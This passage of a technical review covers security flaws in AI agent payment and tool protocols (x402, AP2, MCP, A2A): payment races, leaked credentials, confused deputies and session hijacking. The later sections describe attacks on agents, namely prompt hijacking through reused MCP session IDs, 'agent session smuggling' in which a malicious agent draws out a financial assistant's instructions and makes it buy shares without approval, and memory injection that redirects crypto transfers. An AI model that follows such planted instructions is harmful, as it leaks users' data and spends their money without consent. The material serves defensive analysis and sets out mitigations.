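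Timing can cause losses even when a facilitator's checks are correct. The 15 facilitators accept authorizations with as little as 3 to 7 seconds left before expiry. If the seller's work takes longer than that, the authorization can pass verification but expire before settlement. A seller that has already delivered then goes unpaid, and the facilitator pays the fee for the failed attempt.

The measured losses to facilitators are small so far. Failed settlements had cost them about $5,800 of the roughly $202,000 they paid in fees. On Solana, a wallet needs a separate account for each token, with a refundable deposit of about $0.25. Facilitators paid this deposit for 37,959 accounts, or about $9,500, and an account's owner can close it and collect the deposit. Five owners created more than 1,000 accounts each, and 61% of the accounts closed after fewer than three transfers. Wang and colleagues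 consider this consistent with automated abuse but don't claim to have identified any attacks.

They recommend that facilitators reserve the nonce at verification, repeat the checks before settlement, accept only a fixed list of actions and cap the fees they pay. They reported their findings to 14 of the 15 operators in January 2026. By 6 February, Coinbase, PayAI and Mogami had confirmed six distinct vulnerabilities and fixed some of them.

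### Two charges against one budget

Many of these failures are check-then-act races. Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 and two charges of 60 arrive at the same moment. Both requests read the budget as 100 and pass the check, because neither has subtracted anything yet. Both charges go through, and the agent has spent 120. If each request subtracts 60 from the figure it read, the record will show 40 left. The agent's owner loses the extra 20, and any rule that relied on the budget has failed without an error message.

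The CoralOS budget flaw that Louck reported was a race of this kind. Version 1.4.0 fixed it by combining the check and the deduction into a single step that only one request can perform at a time. Louck did not demonstrate the flaw on a running system, but did test a gateway that uses the same fix. When three simultaneous requests each tried to take 60 from a budget of 100, only one succeeded.

How often a race succeeds depends on the server's setup. In Louck's test of AP2's sample token store, the double payment never succeeded with one worker process. With two processes, its success rate rose from 30% to 57% as the gap between the check and the update grew from 0.1 to 2 milliseconds, and a synchronized start raised it to 100%.

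A single worker is safe because it finishes both the check and the update before switching to another request. A developer who tests on one worker will therefore never see the problem, which may appear only when the business adds a second worker to handle more customers. The buyer could then pay twice with a token meant for one purchase.

Louck's remedy is to have the shared database check that a token is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible operation. With this change, four copies of the gateway handled 200 trials without a double payment.

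Sellers face a similar race condition when they don't know the price in advance. For example, an AI service that charges by the token can't calculate the price of an answer until it has generated it. x402's "upto" scheme allows for unknown prices by having the buyer authorize a maximum. In the version that Ling and colleagues tested, from the developer platform Thirdweb, this maximum is an allowance that the seller can draw on repeatedly. Each request triggers a check that some allowance remains, but doesn't reserve the amount it will use.

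The researchers gave a test wallet an allowance of one cent and sent 50 requests at once. The service answered all 50, worth 4.7 cents in total, but collected payment for only four, worth about a tenth of a cent. The researchers attribute the 46 failed payments to an exhausted allowance, but this can't be the whole explanation, because about nine tenths of the allowance was still unspent, enough for several more requests at the average price.

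A limit on settlements may have contributed. Thirdweb's standard template allowed ten settlements per second but accepted requests much faster. In a separate test of 50 requests within a second, the service answered all of them but settled payment for only five. Buyers could also avoid paying by disconnecting early, because the service settled payment only after it had finished answering.

The seller loses in each case. Ling and colleagues blame the overdraft on the x402 protocol, but You and colleagues analyzed a version of "upto" that runs through Permit2 and can be used only once. The flaw therefore seems to lie in the allowance design. Only 39 resources in Coinbase's catalog declared the "upto" scheme in June 2026.

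Ling and colleagues suggest several remedies. The seller can lock the maximum payment in escrow before starting and refund what it doesn't use, which prevents the loss but adds blockchain transactions. It can withhold the answer until the payment settles, though an attacker can still waste the seller's computing power without getting anything for it. Or it can settle after every Δ tokens while sending the answer, so that an interruption loses it at most the price of Δ tokens, which was $0.001 in their setup. For the settlement limit, they suggest turning away requests when the service has no capacity left to charge for them.

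### Pricing hidden tokens

Reliable settlement doesn't help if the price is wrong. Many AI models produce hidden "thinking" tokens before they answer. The seller pays the model's provider for these tokens, but the buyer receives only the visible answer. Ling and colleagues prove that a price based on the visible answer alone cannot be fair to both sides.

Take one visible answer. Depending on how much hidden work went into it, it costs the seller between C_min and C_max. Since the price P depends only on what is visible, it is the same in every case. An honest buyer whose request needed little hidden work overpays by a factor of P/C_min. A buyer who provokes as much hidden work as possible costs the seller C_max/P times what the seller charged. Multiplying the two cancels the price:

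(P / C_min) × (C_max / P) = C_max / C_min ≥ 1 + Θ

Θ is the largest ratio of hidden to visible tokens that the request can produce. The last step assumes that both kinds of token cost the same. Changing the price only moves the burden from one side to the other. At least one of the two factors must be √(1 + Θ) or more, and the best compromise is P = √(C_min × C_max).

Suppose a 100-token answer can involve from 0 to 800 hidden tokens, so Θ is 8 and the cost ranges from 100 to 900 units. At the compromise price of 300, an honest buyer whose answer uses no hidden tokens pays three times the cost, and the seller recovers a third of its cost from a manipulative buyer whose answer uses all 800.

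Ling and colleagues also estimate that a buyer could raise a seller's costs by a factor of 35 to 3,213, depending on the model. These estimates go beyond the theorem because they multiply the effect of hidden tokens by the effect of longer visible answers. A seller that charges per visible token would be paid for the longer answers, so the larger factors matter to sellers who charge a fixed price per request, as almost all AI services in Coinbase's catalog do. For the ten models the researchers considered, Θ ranged from 1.2 to 14.3, which puts the unavoidable gap between about 1.5 and 3.9. They took the Θ values from published research rather than measuring them.

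The theorem covers only prices based on the visible answer. A seller that is billed for hidden tokens can avoid the limit by passing the charge on, though the buyer then has to trust the count. Ling and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could observe the hidden work and certify the price. In the meantime, they propose a surcharge that estimates hidden tokens from visible ones. This can cover the seller's costs on average, but the theorem still applies because the surcharge depends on the visible answer, so a buyer who deliberately provokes extra work can still cost the seller more than they pay.

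### Replayed mandates in AP2

AP2's signed mandates can have the same two weaknesses as x402's payment proofs. A mandate with a valid signature might be accepted more than once, or in a transaction other than the one the user approved. Lan, Kaul and colleagues studied both failures in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (February 2026), when version 0.1 of AP2 was current. The agent's owner is most likely to lose money, by paying again for something they approved once.

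Lan and colleagues propose a verifier that checks each mandate when it is used. One check ties the mandate to its transaction, and the other marks it as consumed. When the researchers removed each check in turn, they found that the two prevent different failures and that a secure system needs both. Marking a mandate as consumed doesn't stop it from being spent on the wrong purchase, and without that mark, an agent that retries after a lost reply could send a correctly tied mandate twice. The memory the verifier needs depends on the largest number of transactions in progress at once, so its record doesn't keep growing as it processes more of them.

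Version 0.2, published two months later, addresses both failures through the checkout hash in its closed mandates and the rule about waiting for a rejection receipt. Any verifier can compare the hashes, but the receipt rule still depends on verifiers keeping a record of which mandates they have accepted.

The sample code for version 0.2 does not do this reliably. Louck reports that it never checks whether a nonce is fresh, and attributes the omission to the specification. The race in the token store is a separate fault. A company that builds on the sample code would need to add the freshness check and make the token store update atomic before running more than one worker.

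## Leaked, stolen and over-broad credentials

Marking a mandate or token as used prevents a second payment, but the server still has to decide whether the first request came from the right party, usually by checking a credential. When an agent sends a weather subscriber's token, for example, the server can confirm that the token is genuine and hasn't expired. This shows that the subscriber approved some access at some point, but not who is sending the token now, whom that sender is working for, or whether the subscriber approved this particular action.

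### Secrets in logs and files

CoralOS gives each agent a secret for connecting to its MCP server. Louck found that this secret is part of the web address the agent connects to. Servers and monitoring services often record web addresses, and CoralOS itself logs the full address of each request at its default logging level. Anyone who can read the logs, including operations staff, can collect working secrets.

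In Louck's test of CoralOS, an agent's secret appeared in the logs within 138 milliseconds of the session's creation because the agent's own process had logged its settings, including the secret. The secret can also leak when the web address containing it is logged. Louck recommends moving the secret from the address to a request header, and notes that less detailed logging would also keep the address out of the logs. Neither change would necessarily stop an agent from logging its own settings.

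Louck used the stolen secret to connect to the MCP server, which returned its full list of capabilities. The secret also worked on a second CoralOS interface. According to Louck, a thief could watch the tool calls between agents in that session, run up the operator's bill for model use and submit unauthorized payment claims. Louck demonstrated the access but does not report submitting a false claim.

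The uAgents framework exposes secrets that last longer. It saves an agent's identity key and wallet key in an unencrypted file in the directory the agent runs from, with the system's default permissions. Another program that can read the file could impersonate the agent and empty its wallet. Louck found this flaw by reading the code. Encrypting the file would help only if the decryption key were stored elsewhere. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for handling agents' secrets, makes this an explicit condition for protecting stored credentials.

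AP2's sample code writes signed records to its debug logs. The records use SD-JWT, a format that lets the holder reveal only selected fields to each recipient. Operations staff who read the logs may therefore see details meant only for a merchant or payment company.

A leaked mandate is less useful to a thief than a leaked key, because AP2 ties each Payment Mandate to its own checkout. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* lists the theft of a signed mandate among the threats this rule addresses.

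Credential leaks also occur in other agent software. Yu and colleagues cite an audit that found exploitable leaks in 520 of 17,022 agent skills, or about 3%.

Making credentials expire quickly can limit the damage. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens and requires clients and servers to store tokens securely. Expiry protects well against someone who finds an old log file, but much less against someone who reads the log as the server writes it, as Louck's 138-millisecond figure illustrates.

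### Servers that do not check the caller

An attacker doesn't need to steal a credential if the server doesn't require one. The sample merchant server in AP2's Python code offers five operations over MCP (searching the stock, checking a product, assembling a cart, creating a checkout and completing it), and none of them requires the caller to log in. When Louck ran the server and sent it requests from an unauthenticated client, it replied as it would to a legitimate agent.

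A shop has good reason to let strangers browse its stock, so the missing login matters mainly for completing a checkout. Louck's test shows that the merchant cannot tell the buyer's agent from any other program that supplies the same details. It does not establish Louck's claim that calling the checkout operation directly bypasses AP2's mandates entirely. The operation still takes a payment token and a reference to a Checkout Mandate, and Louck does not report completing a purchase without valid ones.

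The sample credentials provider has a similar flaw. It issues a payment credential to any agent that presents a valid mandate, without checking which agent that is. AP2 mandates are meant to prove what the user approved, but the sample code also accepts them as proof of the caller's identity, which makes them bearer credentials.

The provider can also accept a mandate from an untrusted signer if its file of trusted authorities is missing. Normally, the Python code checks that a chain of certificates links the signer to an authority listed in that file. Without the file, the code continues with an empty list and skips the check, so it would accept a mandate signed with a certificate that anyone could have made. A safer program would reject every mandate until an operator restored the file.

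Google's Go version of the sample code avoids these three flaws, but it shares others with the Python version.

| Flaw in the Python sample code | Also in the Go version? |
|---|---|
| The merchant server accepts unauthenticated callers | No |
| The credentials provider does not check who presents a mandate | No, it checks a list of permitted callers |
| A missing file of trusted authorities disables the certificate check | No |
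| Debug logs contain signed records | Yes |
| The code does not check whether a token has been revoked | Yes |

The Go version shows that a developer can add the missing caller checks without changing the protocol. These checks also follow from AP2's security rules, which require developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. The last two flaws are in both versions or in code they share, so switching languages would not remove them. A revocation check matters most after a leak, because revoking a stolen token has no effect if the server doesn't check for revocations.

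### Borrowed authority

A trusted server can identify a caller correctly and still use its own rights to do something the caller isn't allowed to do. Security researchers call such a server a confused deputy, a term that Yu and colleagues trace to a 1988 paper by N. Hardy.

Suppose a company runs an MCP server that holds the key to a paid weather archive. The finance team's agent is allowed to use the archive, but the marketing team's agent is not. If the server accepts requests from both agents and uses the same key each time, the archive will answer both. Every credential is valid, and the archive cannot distinguish the marketing agent's requests from the finance agent's.

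The current MCP specification addresses part of this problem by binding tokens to servers. A token can specify its audience, the service meant to receive it. An MCP client must state which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token issued for a different service. If the server needs to call another service, such as the archive, it must use a separate token, not the one it received from the client.

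Forwarding the client's token, known as token passthrough, can look harmless because it seems to preserve the client's identity. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains several ways in which it goes wrong:

- The archive may assume that the MCP server has already validated the token.
- A client that can use the same token directly with the archive can avoid the MCP server's rate limits and monitoring.
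- The archive's logs may attribute requests to the wrong party, which makes an incident harder to investigate.
- An attacker who takes over one service can use the tokens it receives at every other service that accepts them.

The ban on token passthrough has limits. The client's request for a particular audience takes effect only if the authorization server supports such requests. Audience checks also don't determine whether a caller may perform a given action. If the MCP server uses one shared token for the archive, the archive can identify only the server, so any check that distinguishes the finance agent from the marketing agent must happen at the server or earlier. A server can therefore obey the ban and still be a confused deputy.

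The problem can also arise at login when an MCP server acts as a proxy for an outside service, such as a company's email provider, and uses a single client identity there for all its own clients. After the user approves the proxy once, the outside service may store the approval in a browser cookie and skip its consent page next time. An attacker can register a new client with the proxy and trick the user into opening a link that starts a login for it. The outside service treats this as another login through the approved proxy and skips the consent page, so the attacker's client gains access to the user's account.

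The user approved the proxy but not the attacker's client. MCP therefore requires the proxy to obtain separate consent for each client before contacting the outside service. The consent page must name the client, list the permissions it requests and show where the tokens will go. The July 2026 specification also deprecated dynamic client registration, the feature that lets an attacker add a client, but proxies that still support it need the consent check.

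### Measuring caller identity confusion

In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how often MCP servers fail to tie authorization to the caller, a flaw they call caller identity confusion. It can occur when a server obtains access for one agent and then uses that access for any other agent that calls it. Those other agents don't have to steal a token, because the server already holds one.

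The researchers collected the code of 6,137 MCP servers, 2,421 in Python and 3,716 in JavaScript or TypeScript. Their analysis tool, MCPAuthChecker, finds the point where each incoming tool call starts to run code. It follows the possible paths from there to sensitive operations, such as running a system command or reading a file, and looks for an authorization check that applies to that call. When the code contains a check whose effect is unclear, the tool runs the server and makes test calls.

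Huang and colleagues classed 2,846 servers as insecure, or 46.4% of the sample. Adding up the categories in their more detailed breakdown gives the following totals:

| How the server handles authorization | Servers | Share of classified servers |
|---|---|---|
| Checks it correctly for each call | 2,554 | 47% |
| Does not check it | 1,279 | 24% |
| Checks it once, then reuses the stored result | 242 | 4% |
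| Checks it while running, but relies on shared memory or incomplete checks | 1,639 | 30% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because one server can have tools with different flaws. The paper's percentages imply that this breakdown covers about 5,400 servers, and 2,846 is 53% of those. The lower figure of 46.4% comes from dividing by all 6,137 servers, which in effect counts more than 700 unclassified servers as secure.

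The breakdown also qualifies the paper's claim that most servers rely on an authorization that persists after the first approval, since at most 1,881 servers, about 35% of those classified, fall into the two groups that could fit this description. Servers with no checks at all are far more common than servers that check once and store the result.

Popular servers were no more likely to have secure authorization than obscure ones. Of servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, 35% were secure, compared with 48% of those with 50 or fewer. The popular group contains only about 66 servers, so the difference may not mean much.

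To test their tool, the researchers manually examined 100 randomly chosen projects. The tool found 92.3% of the authorization logic in the Python projects and 90.1% in the others. If the tool misses a check, it may classify a secure server as insecure, which would raise the overall rate somewhat.

The number of these servers that have more than one caller is more important. Many MCP servers run on a user's own computer and serve a single agent. If such a server holds only that user's token, there is no other caller to confuse with the user's agent. The attack in the study works only if the attacker can reach a server that a legitimate user has already authorized, and the study doesn't count how many servers can be reached this way.

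MCP's rules also allow servers without authorization. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), from the previous version of the specification, made it optional. For local servers, current guidance recommends a direct channel between client and server, or requiring a token or otherwise restricting access if the server uses a web connection. The 46.4% therefore measures how much published code lacks a proper check, and the share of running servers that a stranger could misuse is probably lower.

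The flaw can be serious on servers that outsiders can reach. The researchers separately examined 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 stars each and found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server. Other developers or researchers had already reported two of these, and the maintainers of a third had fixed it by publication. The other five were still in the disclosure process.

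Another example is a server that logs in to the workplace chat service Slack with a powerful token when it starts, then accepts tool calls from anyone who can reach it. A stranger could read or post messages through this server. On Slack's side, this would look like normal activity from a valid account. Huang and colleagues tested such cases on their own machines and did not attack live services.

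They recommend creating a separate session for each connection during MCP's opening handshake and tying the user's token and the caller's identity to that session. The July 2026 release removed the handshake, so servers on the current version need another way to apply the same principle. The specification now requires any server that implements authorization to verify every incoming request.

### Why agents make these problems worse

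Leaked secrets, missing logins and confused deputies existed before AI agents, but agents make them worse, partly because a single agent may hold credentials for many services. Yu and colleagues describe agents that call model providers, send messages and manage cloud accounts, using keys stored in environment variables or databases. An attacker who takes over such an agent can reach all of these accounts at once.

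Developers usually let an agent act by giving it a reusable secret, which Yu and colleagues call "authorization by exposure". If an attacker uses prompt injection to trick a coding agent into revealing its GitHub token, the attacker can keep using the token after the agent has finished its task. A more careful model might have refused to reveal the token, but switching models afterwards doesn't revoke it.

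Agents also work without constant supervision, which encourages developers to make approvals last. An agent that stopped for a login before every tool call would be little use for long tasks. Huang and colleagues argue that servers store authorization partly for this reason. The server can then apply the stored approval to requests that the user never sees.

The identity of the original user can also get lost. An ordinary web application keeps track of who is logged in and can attach that identity to each request. In an agent system, a model's output triggers the request, and developers can't rely on the model to preserve the user's identity or pass it on. If the agent then delegates the task to another agent, the server may receive a request from a program the user has never heard of. Neither paper tests these plausible explanations by comparing agents with ordinary software that has the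 same access.

### Approving one operation at a time

Yu and colleagues propose the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), which lets an agent use a secret without ever holding it. A separate program, the custodian, stores the secret in encrypted form. The agent has only a reference to the secret, which gives no access by itself. A request then goes through four steps:

1. The agent proposes an operation, such as buying one report from the weather archive.
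2. The custodian issues a random value that works only once, and a trusted app shows the proposed operation to the user.
3. The user approves it with a passkey, a login key held on a device such as a phone, which signs the operation and the random value together.
4. The custodian checks the signature, unlocks the secret, performs the operation and returns the result to the agent.

The signature covers the value

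β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

where H is a hash function, r is the single-use random value, o is the full description of the operation, and ‖ means joining data end to end. The label shows that the signature is for this purpose. The description states what the operation does, which secret it uses, who may carry it out, when the approval expires and how many times it applies. If an attacker changes the seller or the price, H(o) changes and the signature no longer matches. If the attacker resends the same approval, the custodian rejects it because r has already been used.

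The passkey also produces the key that unlocks the secret, so someone who copies the custodian's stored data can't read the secrets in it. Tying a token to a client's key would make a stolen copy useless elsewhere, but an attacker who controls the agent could still use the token through the agent. Under SUDP, that attacker can propose operations but can't carry one out without approval.

Yu and colleagues prove these properties under standard cryptographic assumptions and several conditions on how developers build the system. For example, the approval screen must show every detail that affects what the operation does. They leave verification with automated proof tools to future work. They also compare SUDP with ten alternatives, none of which fully meets all four of their core requirements. In general, secret managers keep credentials away from the agent but don't tie the user's approval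 to one operation, while delegation schemes record who gave permission but leave the agent with a reusable credential. The researchers chose the requirements and rated the systems themselves, so the comparison is more useful for showing these gaps than for ranking the systems.

SUDP adds little computing time. On one machine, a call through SUDP took an average of 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call with a token, and the request for approval added 509 bytes. These figures come from 100 runs with a software substitute for the passkey and exclude the time a person takes to read and approve the request. That delay would be far longer than the network and computing time in a purchase like the one-cent weather reading. Yu and colleagues leave open how much of a burden human approval would be.

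To avoid constant prompts, a user can sign a standing grant, which allows any number of operations of a certain kind until it expires. The agent still doesn't hold the secret, but a compromised agent can misuse the grant repeatedly within its limits. This weakens the main promise of SUDP, because the grant gives the agent what Yu and colleagues call reusable authority, the ability to cause more than one operation. A narrow grant with a short expiry reduces the possible damage but brings back some of the prompts.

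The custodian is also a new target because it decrypts its protected data in memory while it performs an operation. An attacker who controls it at that moment could read other secrets stored there. Yu and colleagues suggest running it on hardware that shields its memory. Shielding does not help if the user approves a harmful operation, and people who face many prompts may stop reading them.

SUDP works with existing services because the custodian presents the same credential that the agent would have used. For the same reason, it doesn't fix flaws in those services. AP2's sample merchant would still accept unauthenticated callers, and an MCP server that keeps its own Slack login would still share it with every caller until its developer moved the login to a custodian or added a check.

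## Hijacked and mixed-up sessions

A web server handles each request separately. If an agent adds a weather forecast to its basket in one request and checks out in the next, the server must connect the two. The agent's credential may identify the customer, but one customer can have several agents or conversations running at once, so many servers keep a separate session for each. An attacker who attaches a request to someone else's session may see that customer's data or change their order. A faulty server can also mix up sessions without an attacker.

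### How a server recognizes a returning client

A local MCP server usually has only one client, but a remote server has many. Older versions of MCP let a remote server tell its clients apart by session ID. This worked much like a website's cookie, a small value that a browser stores and automatically sends back to the site that set it.

Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, lists five kinds of information that MCP servers tied to a session:

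- the protocol version and optional features that both sides agreed to use
- unfinished exchanges, in which the server has asked for more input partway through a tool call
- application state, such as a shopping basket, an open browser or a database transaction
- the tools currently on offer to the client
- the client's subscriptions to notices of changes

The Agentic AI Foundation explains that a server that used sessions also had to keep each client's connection in memory. The session ID could therefore determine both whose basket a request changed and which client received the reply.

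A safe server uses the login token to identify the user, then checks that this user is entitled to the session that the session ID refers to. If it checks only the session ID, anyone who has the ID can use the session. This makes the ID a bearer credential, much like the agent secret that CoralOS put in its web addresses.

According to a security report on GitHub, only two of MCP's ten official software development kits, those for C# and Go, tied session IDs to users. Alexander describes the missing check in the Python kit, where any logged-in user with a leaked session ID could take over another user's session. In the Ruby kit, a new connection with an existing session ID replaced the old one. Someone with a leaked ID would then receive the replies meant for the original client, which would receive nothing. The Python kit rejects a second connection with the same ID, which protects the replies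 but doesn't check who owns the session.

These flaws matter only if an attacker can learn a session ID and the session gives access to something valuable. The GitHub report acknowledges the second condition, but notes that tool replies alone can contain confidential data.

### Guessed and reused identifiers

Model Context Protocol (2025), the security guidance published with the November 2025 specification, describes two ways an attacker can misuse a session ID. In the first, impersonation, the attacker sends requests with the ID and the server treats them as the legitimate user's.

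In the second attack, the attacker adds a message to the victim's session. This can happen when several copies of a server share a queue and file messages under the session ID alone. One copy accepts the attacker's message, and another delivers it to the victim's client as if it were genuine. Such a message can also change which tools the server offers, so a client may end up with tools that its user doesn't know about.

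The guidance requires unpredictable session IDs and forbids servers from using sessions as proof of identity. It also recommends storing session data under both the session ID and the user's identity, taken from the verified token, so that a stolen ID is useless to anyone logged in as a different user. The guidance only recommends this measure, although it protects more completely than an unpredictable ID, which offers no defense once it leaks.

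JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) reports a flaw that made session IDs predictable in oatpp-mcp, an MCP library for the C++ web framework Oat++. The library used the memory address of each session's record as the session ID. Programs often reuse a memory address after freeing it, so a new client could receive an ID that an attacker had already seen. The attacker could then send requests under that ID, and the server would deliver the replies to the new client.

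JFrog, a software security company, demonstrated the effect with a Claude client connected to a test server that recommended software packages. When the user asked for an image-processing package, Claude presented the attacker's choice instead of the server's. JFrog calls this "prompt hijacking". The attacker can control the reply whichever model the client uses. A more careful model might question a suspicious package, but it has little reason to doubt the reply's source, because the reply arrives through the right tool and answers the user's question.

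The attack requires network access to the server and works only if the server uses an older connection method called HTTP with Server-Sent Events. JFrog's advisory for the flaw, *oatpp-mcp prompt hijacking* (2025), rates it as medium severity, 6.8 out of 10. The advisory was published on 20 October 2025 and lists no mitigation.

JFrog recommends adding a well-known safeguard, session IDs with at least 128 bits of randomness. An attacker who made a billion guesses a second would need more than 10²¹ years to try half the possible IDs. JFrog also wants clients to reject replies that don't match a request they sent. Many clients number their messages in sequence, so an attacker can easily produce a number the client accepts.

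### Asana's customer data exposure

Data can also leak between customers without an attack. On 1 May 2025, the work-management software company Asana released an MCP server that let customers use their Asana data in AI applications. On 4 June, it discovered a bug in the server that could have exposed "certain information from your Asana domain to other Asana MCP users", according to its notice to customers, quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025).

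The exposure covered only the kinds of data that an MCP user had permission to access. Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025) lists task details, project information, comments and uploaded files among them, and gives Asana's estimate that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. Asana said the exposure did not result from hacking. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another company's data, but Asana asked customers to check what they had accessed and delete anything that wasn't theirs, so Asana evidently couldn't rule this out.

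Asana took the server down and fixed the bug, but did not notify affected customers until 16 June, 12 days after the discovery. Until that day, its public status updates, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), had described the outage only as maintenance. The server returned on 17 June. Asana had reset every connection, and the security newsletter SANS NewsBites quotes its instruction to customers to reconnect manually.

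The cause remains unclear. SANS NewsBites attributes the exposure to incomplete access controls, but Jessica Lyons of The Register reported that Asana's incident report contained no details of the coding error. The server may have mixed up two sessions, but a database query that failed to filter by customer could have had the same effect. The incident is good evidence that an MCP server shared by many companies can expose one company's data to another, but it does not show that MCP's session design was at fault.

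### CoralOS events and requests from other sites

CoralOS had two session flaws that did not involve guessing an ID. The server divides its work into namespaces, which are supposed to keep groups of sessions separate. It reports events over WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that the server can send messages at any time. Louck found that a listener could receive events from a namespace it wasn't authorized to see, because the server identified the listener but didn't enforce limits on which events it could receive.

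Louck confirmed this on a running server by counting the unauthorized events that arrived, and rated the flaw medium severity. The harm depends on what the events contain and who shares the server. A company that runs CoralOS only for its own staff faces less risk than one that uses namespaces to separate customers.

The other flaw, which Louck rated as high severity, allows cross-site request forgery. A malicious website makes a visitor's browser send a request to a service where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches the login cookie, so the service treats the request as the visitor's own. CoralOS accepted requests from any website and allowed them to include cookies. x402's client had a similar flaw, because it signed login messages without checking which site they were for.

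In Louck's test, the server created a new namespace in response to a request that carried a valid user's cookie and was presented as coming from another site. Louck sent the request from a script, so the test shows that the server would accept it but not that a browser would send it with the cookie. Browsers restrict when they attach cookies to requests from other sites, so a real attack would also depend on how CoralOS configured its cookie.

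Neither flaw involves a model. CoralOS could fix the first by checking a listener's permissions before sending each event, and the second by accepting such requests only from its own site. Both flaws were still present in version 1.4.0.

### MCP after sessions

The final MCP specification of 28 July 2026 removed sessions and made several related changes (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2026). PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) reports that the maintainers had published a release candidate on 21 May and called the update the protocol's largest revision since its launch.

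| | November 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Linking requests | An optional session ID | A handle passed to a tool, if the server needs one |
| Protocol version and features | Agreed in an opening handshake | Included in every request |
| List of tools | Could differ between sessions | Can differ between users but not between connections |
| Replies lost when a connection breaks | The server could redeliver them | The client must send a new request |
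| Notices of changed tools | The server could send them unprompted | The client must ask for them |

Sessions were unreliable partly because the specification never defined how long they lasted. Alexander found that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept the same session until the user closed the application. A shopping basket tied to a session could therefore disappear before the next call or be shared by every conversation in the application.

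With sessions, agents also had to share either all of a session's state or none of it. Alexander gives the example of several agents shopping for one customer that need to share a basket but use separate browsers. With handles, the coordinating agent can give them all the same basket number while each opens its own browser.

The change removes some opportunities for attack. MCP no longer has session IDs, so a server can't wrongly treat one as a login. The change also removes redelivery, which the 2025 guidance warned was one way an attacker's message could reach another client.

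However, an attacker can steal or guess a handle just as they could a session ID. The current Model Context Protocol guidance calls this "state handle hijacking". It forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. As with session IDs, it recommends but does not require that servers tie each handle to a user and reject it from anyone else.

Handles also leak more easily. Alexander acknowledges that they can end up in chat logs, copied text and the instructions one agent gives another, where session IDs did not normally appear. A leak is harmless if the server checks the user's login on every call. Alexander compares such a handle to the ID of a Google document, which can appear in a browser's history without giving strangers access.

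A server without logins can't make this check, so anyone with the handle can use it. Alexander recommends generating these handles with at least 128 bits of randomness and making them expire. The MCP specification can't enforce this advice because it treats a handle as ordinary text.

The new version also lets companies between the client and server, such as gateway operators, cache lists of tools and some other data. The server must label each reply "public" or "private" to show whether these companies can share the stored copy. If a server offers different tools to different customers and wrongly labels its list "public", one customer might receive another's list.

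Most servers should be able to move to the new version easily. In an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, Alexander found that 90% didn't refer to session IDs in their own code, and only 2.5% stored application state under them. The survey counted code repositories, so it doesn't show how many people use the affected servers. Clients may support both versions, and servers that depend on sessions can stay on an older one until their developers convert them, so the older session rules still matter for those servers.

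### Agent session smuggling

A session can also be dangerous even when every message comes from the expected party. Unit 42 describes an attack on A2A called agent session smuggling, in which a malicious agent accepts a legitimate task and then uses the conversation to mislead the agent that assigned it. A2A lets two agents exchange several messages before the task is complete, and the user normally sees only the final answer.

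Unit 42 demonstrated the attack with a financial assistant that asked a malicious research assistant for news about the AI market. In one test, the research assistant asked a series of apparently harmless follow-up questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its system instructions, available tools and the user's chat history. In the other, the research assistant gave extra instructions that led the financial assistant to buy ten shares without the user's approval. The research assistant still supplied the news, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

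These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but they don't measure how often it succeeds across models. Unit 42 had not seen real attackers use it and found no vulnerability in A2A itself.

Tying the session to the right agent would not help, because the malicious agent is the one the financial assistant meant to contact. Signed Agent Cards would not help either, because they would stop only impostors.

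The share purchase is easier to prevent than the leak. Unit 42 recommends that the application pause before any sensitive action and ask the user for approval through a screen or notification that the model can't influence. If ordinary code enforces this step, a misled model can request a purchase but can't complete it without the user's approval. The protection then depends on the user noticing that the purchase is wrong.

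The leak depends much more on the model, since the financial assistant reveals the information in a seemingly normal conversation. Access controls could block the assistant from some data, but it needs some information about the user to do its job. Unit 42 also suggests comparing each message with the original task and ending the session if the conversation strays. That comparison requires judging what a message means, so it could miss a harmful question that seems relevant.

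Unit 42 argues that MCP is less exposed to such attacks because its servers generally don't remember earlier exchanges or use AI models. People typically build MCP servers this way, but the protocol doesn't require it. A server can use a model, and the July 2026 version of the protocol still allows it to ask for more information before completing a request.

### Memory injection in ElizaOS

A false instruction stored in an agent's memory can affect later sessions. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) attacked an agent built on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that carry out cryptocurrency transactions. They planted a false instruction in the agent's stored history through a conversation on one platform. When a user on another platform later asked for a transfer, the agent retrieved the instruction and sent the money to the attacker's address.

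The user's request and session were genuine, and the wallet signed a valid transaction, but the agent had treated an attacker's old message as a reliable record. Patlan and colleagues then built a benchmark with more than 150 blockchain tasks and more than 500 attack cases, and found that models were much more vulnerable to false memories than to ordinary prompt injection. Defenses designed for prompt injection offered limited protection. Further training of the model worked better, which confirms that part of the problem is how the model treats its stored context.

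The framework can also keep each user's memories separate, so that one user's messages never become context for another user's payment. This would stop the cross-platform attack whichever model the agent uses, but it would not protect a user whose own agent stored a false instruction from a web page. A record of where each memory came from would help in that case. Louck cites a similar proposal, in which a memory's authority depends on its origin.

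A list of approved payees, like the one in AP2's open mandates, can limit the damage from false memories that get through. The model could still choose the wrong payee from the list or make a payment the user doesn't want.

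## Attacks that join flaws in several protocols

A purchase can pass through MCP, A2A, AP2 and x402, and each protocol checks only its own part. Suppose the weather agent gets a price from an MCP server and sends it to a purchasing agent over A2A. MCP can establish which server replied, and A2A can establish which agent sent the message, but neither checks whether the price is correct. The purchasing agent may treat the price as verified because it came from a known agent, even though the weather agent only passed it along.

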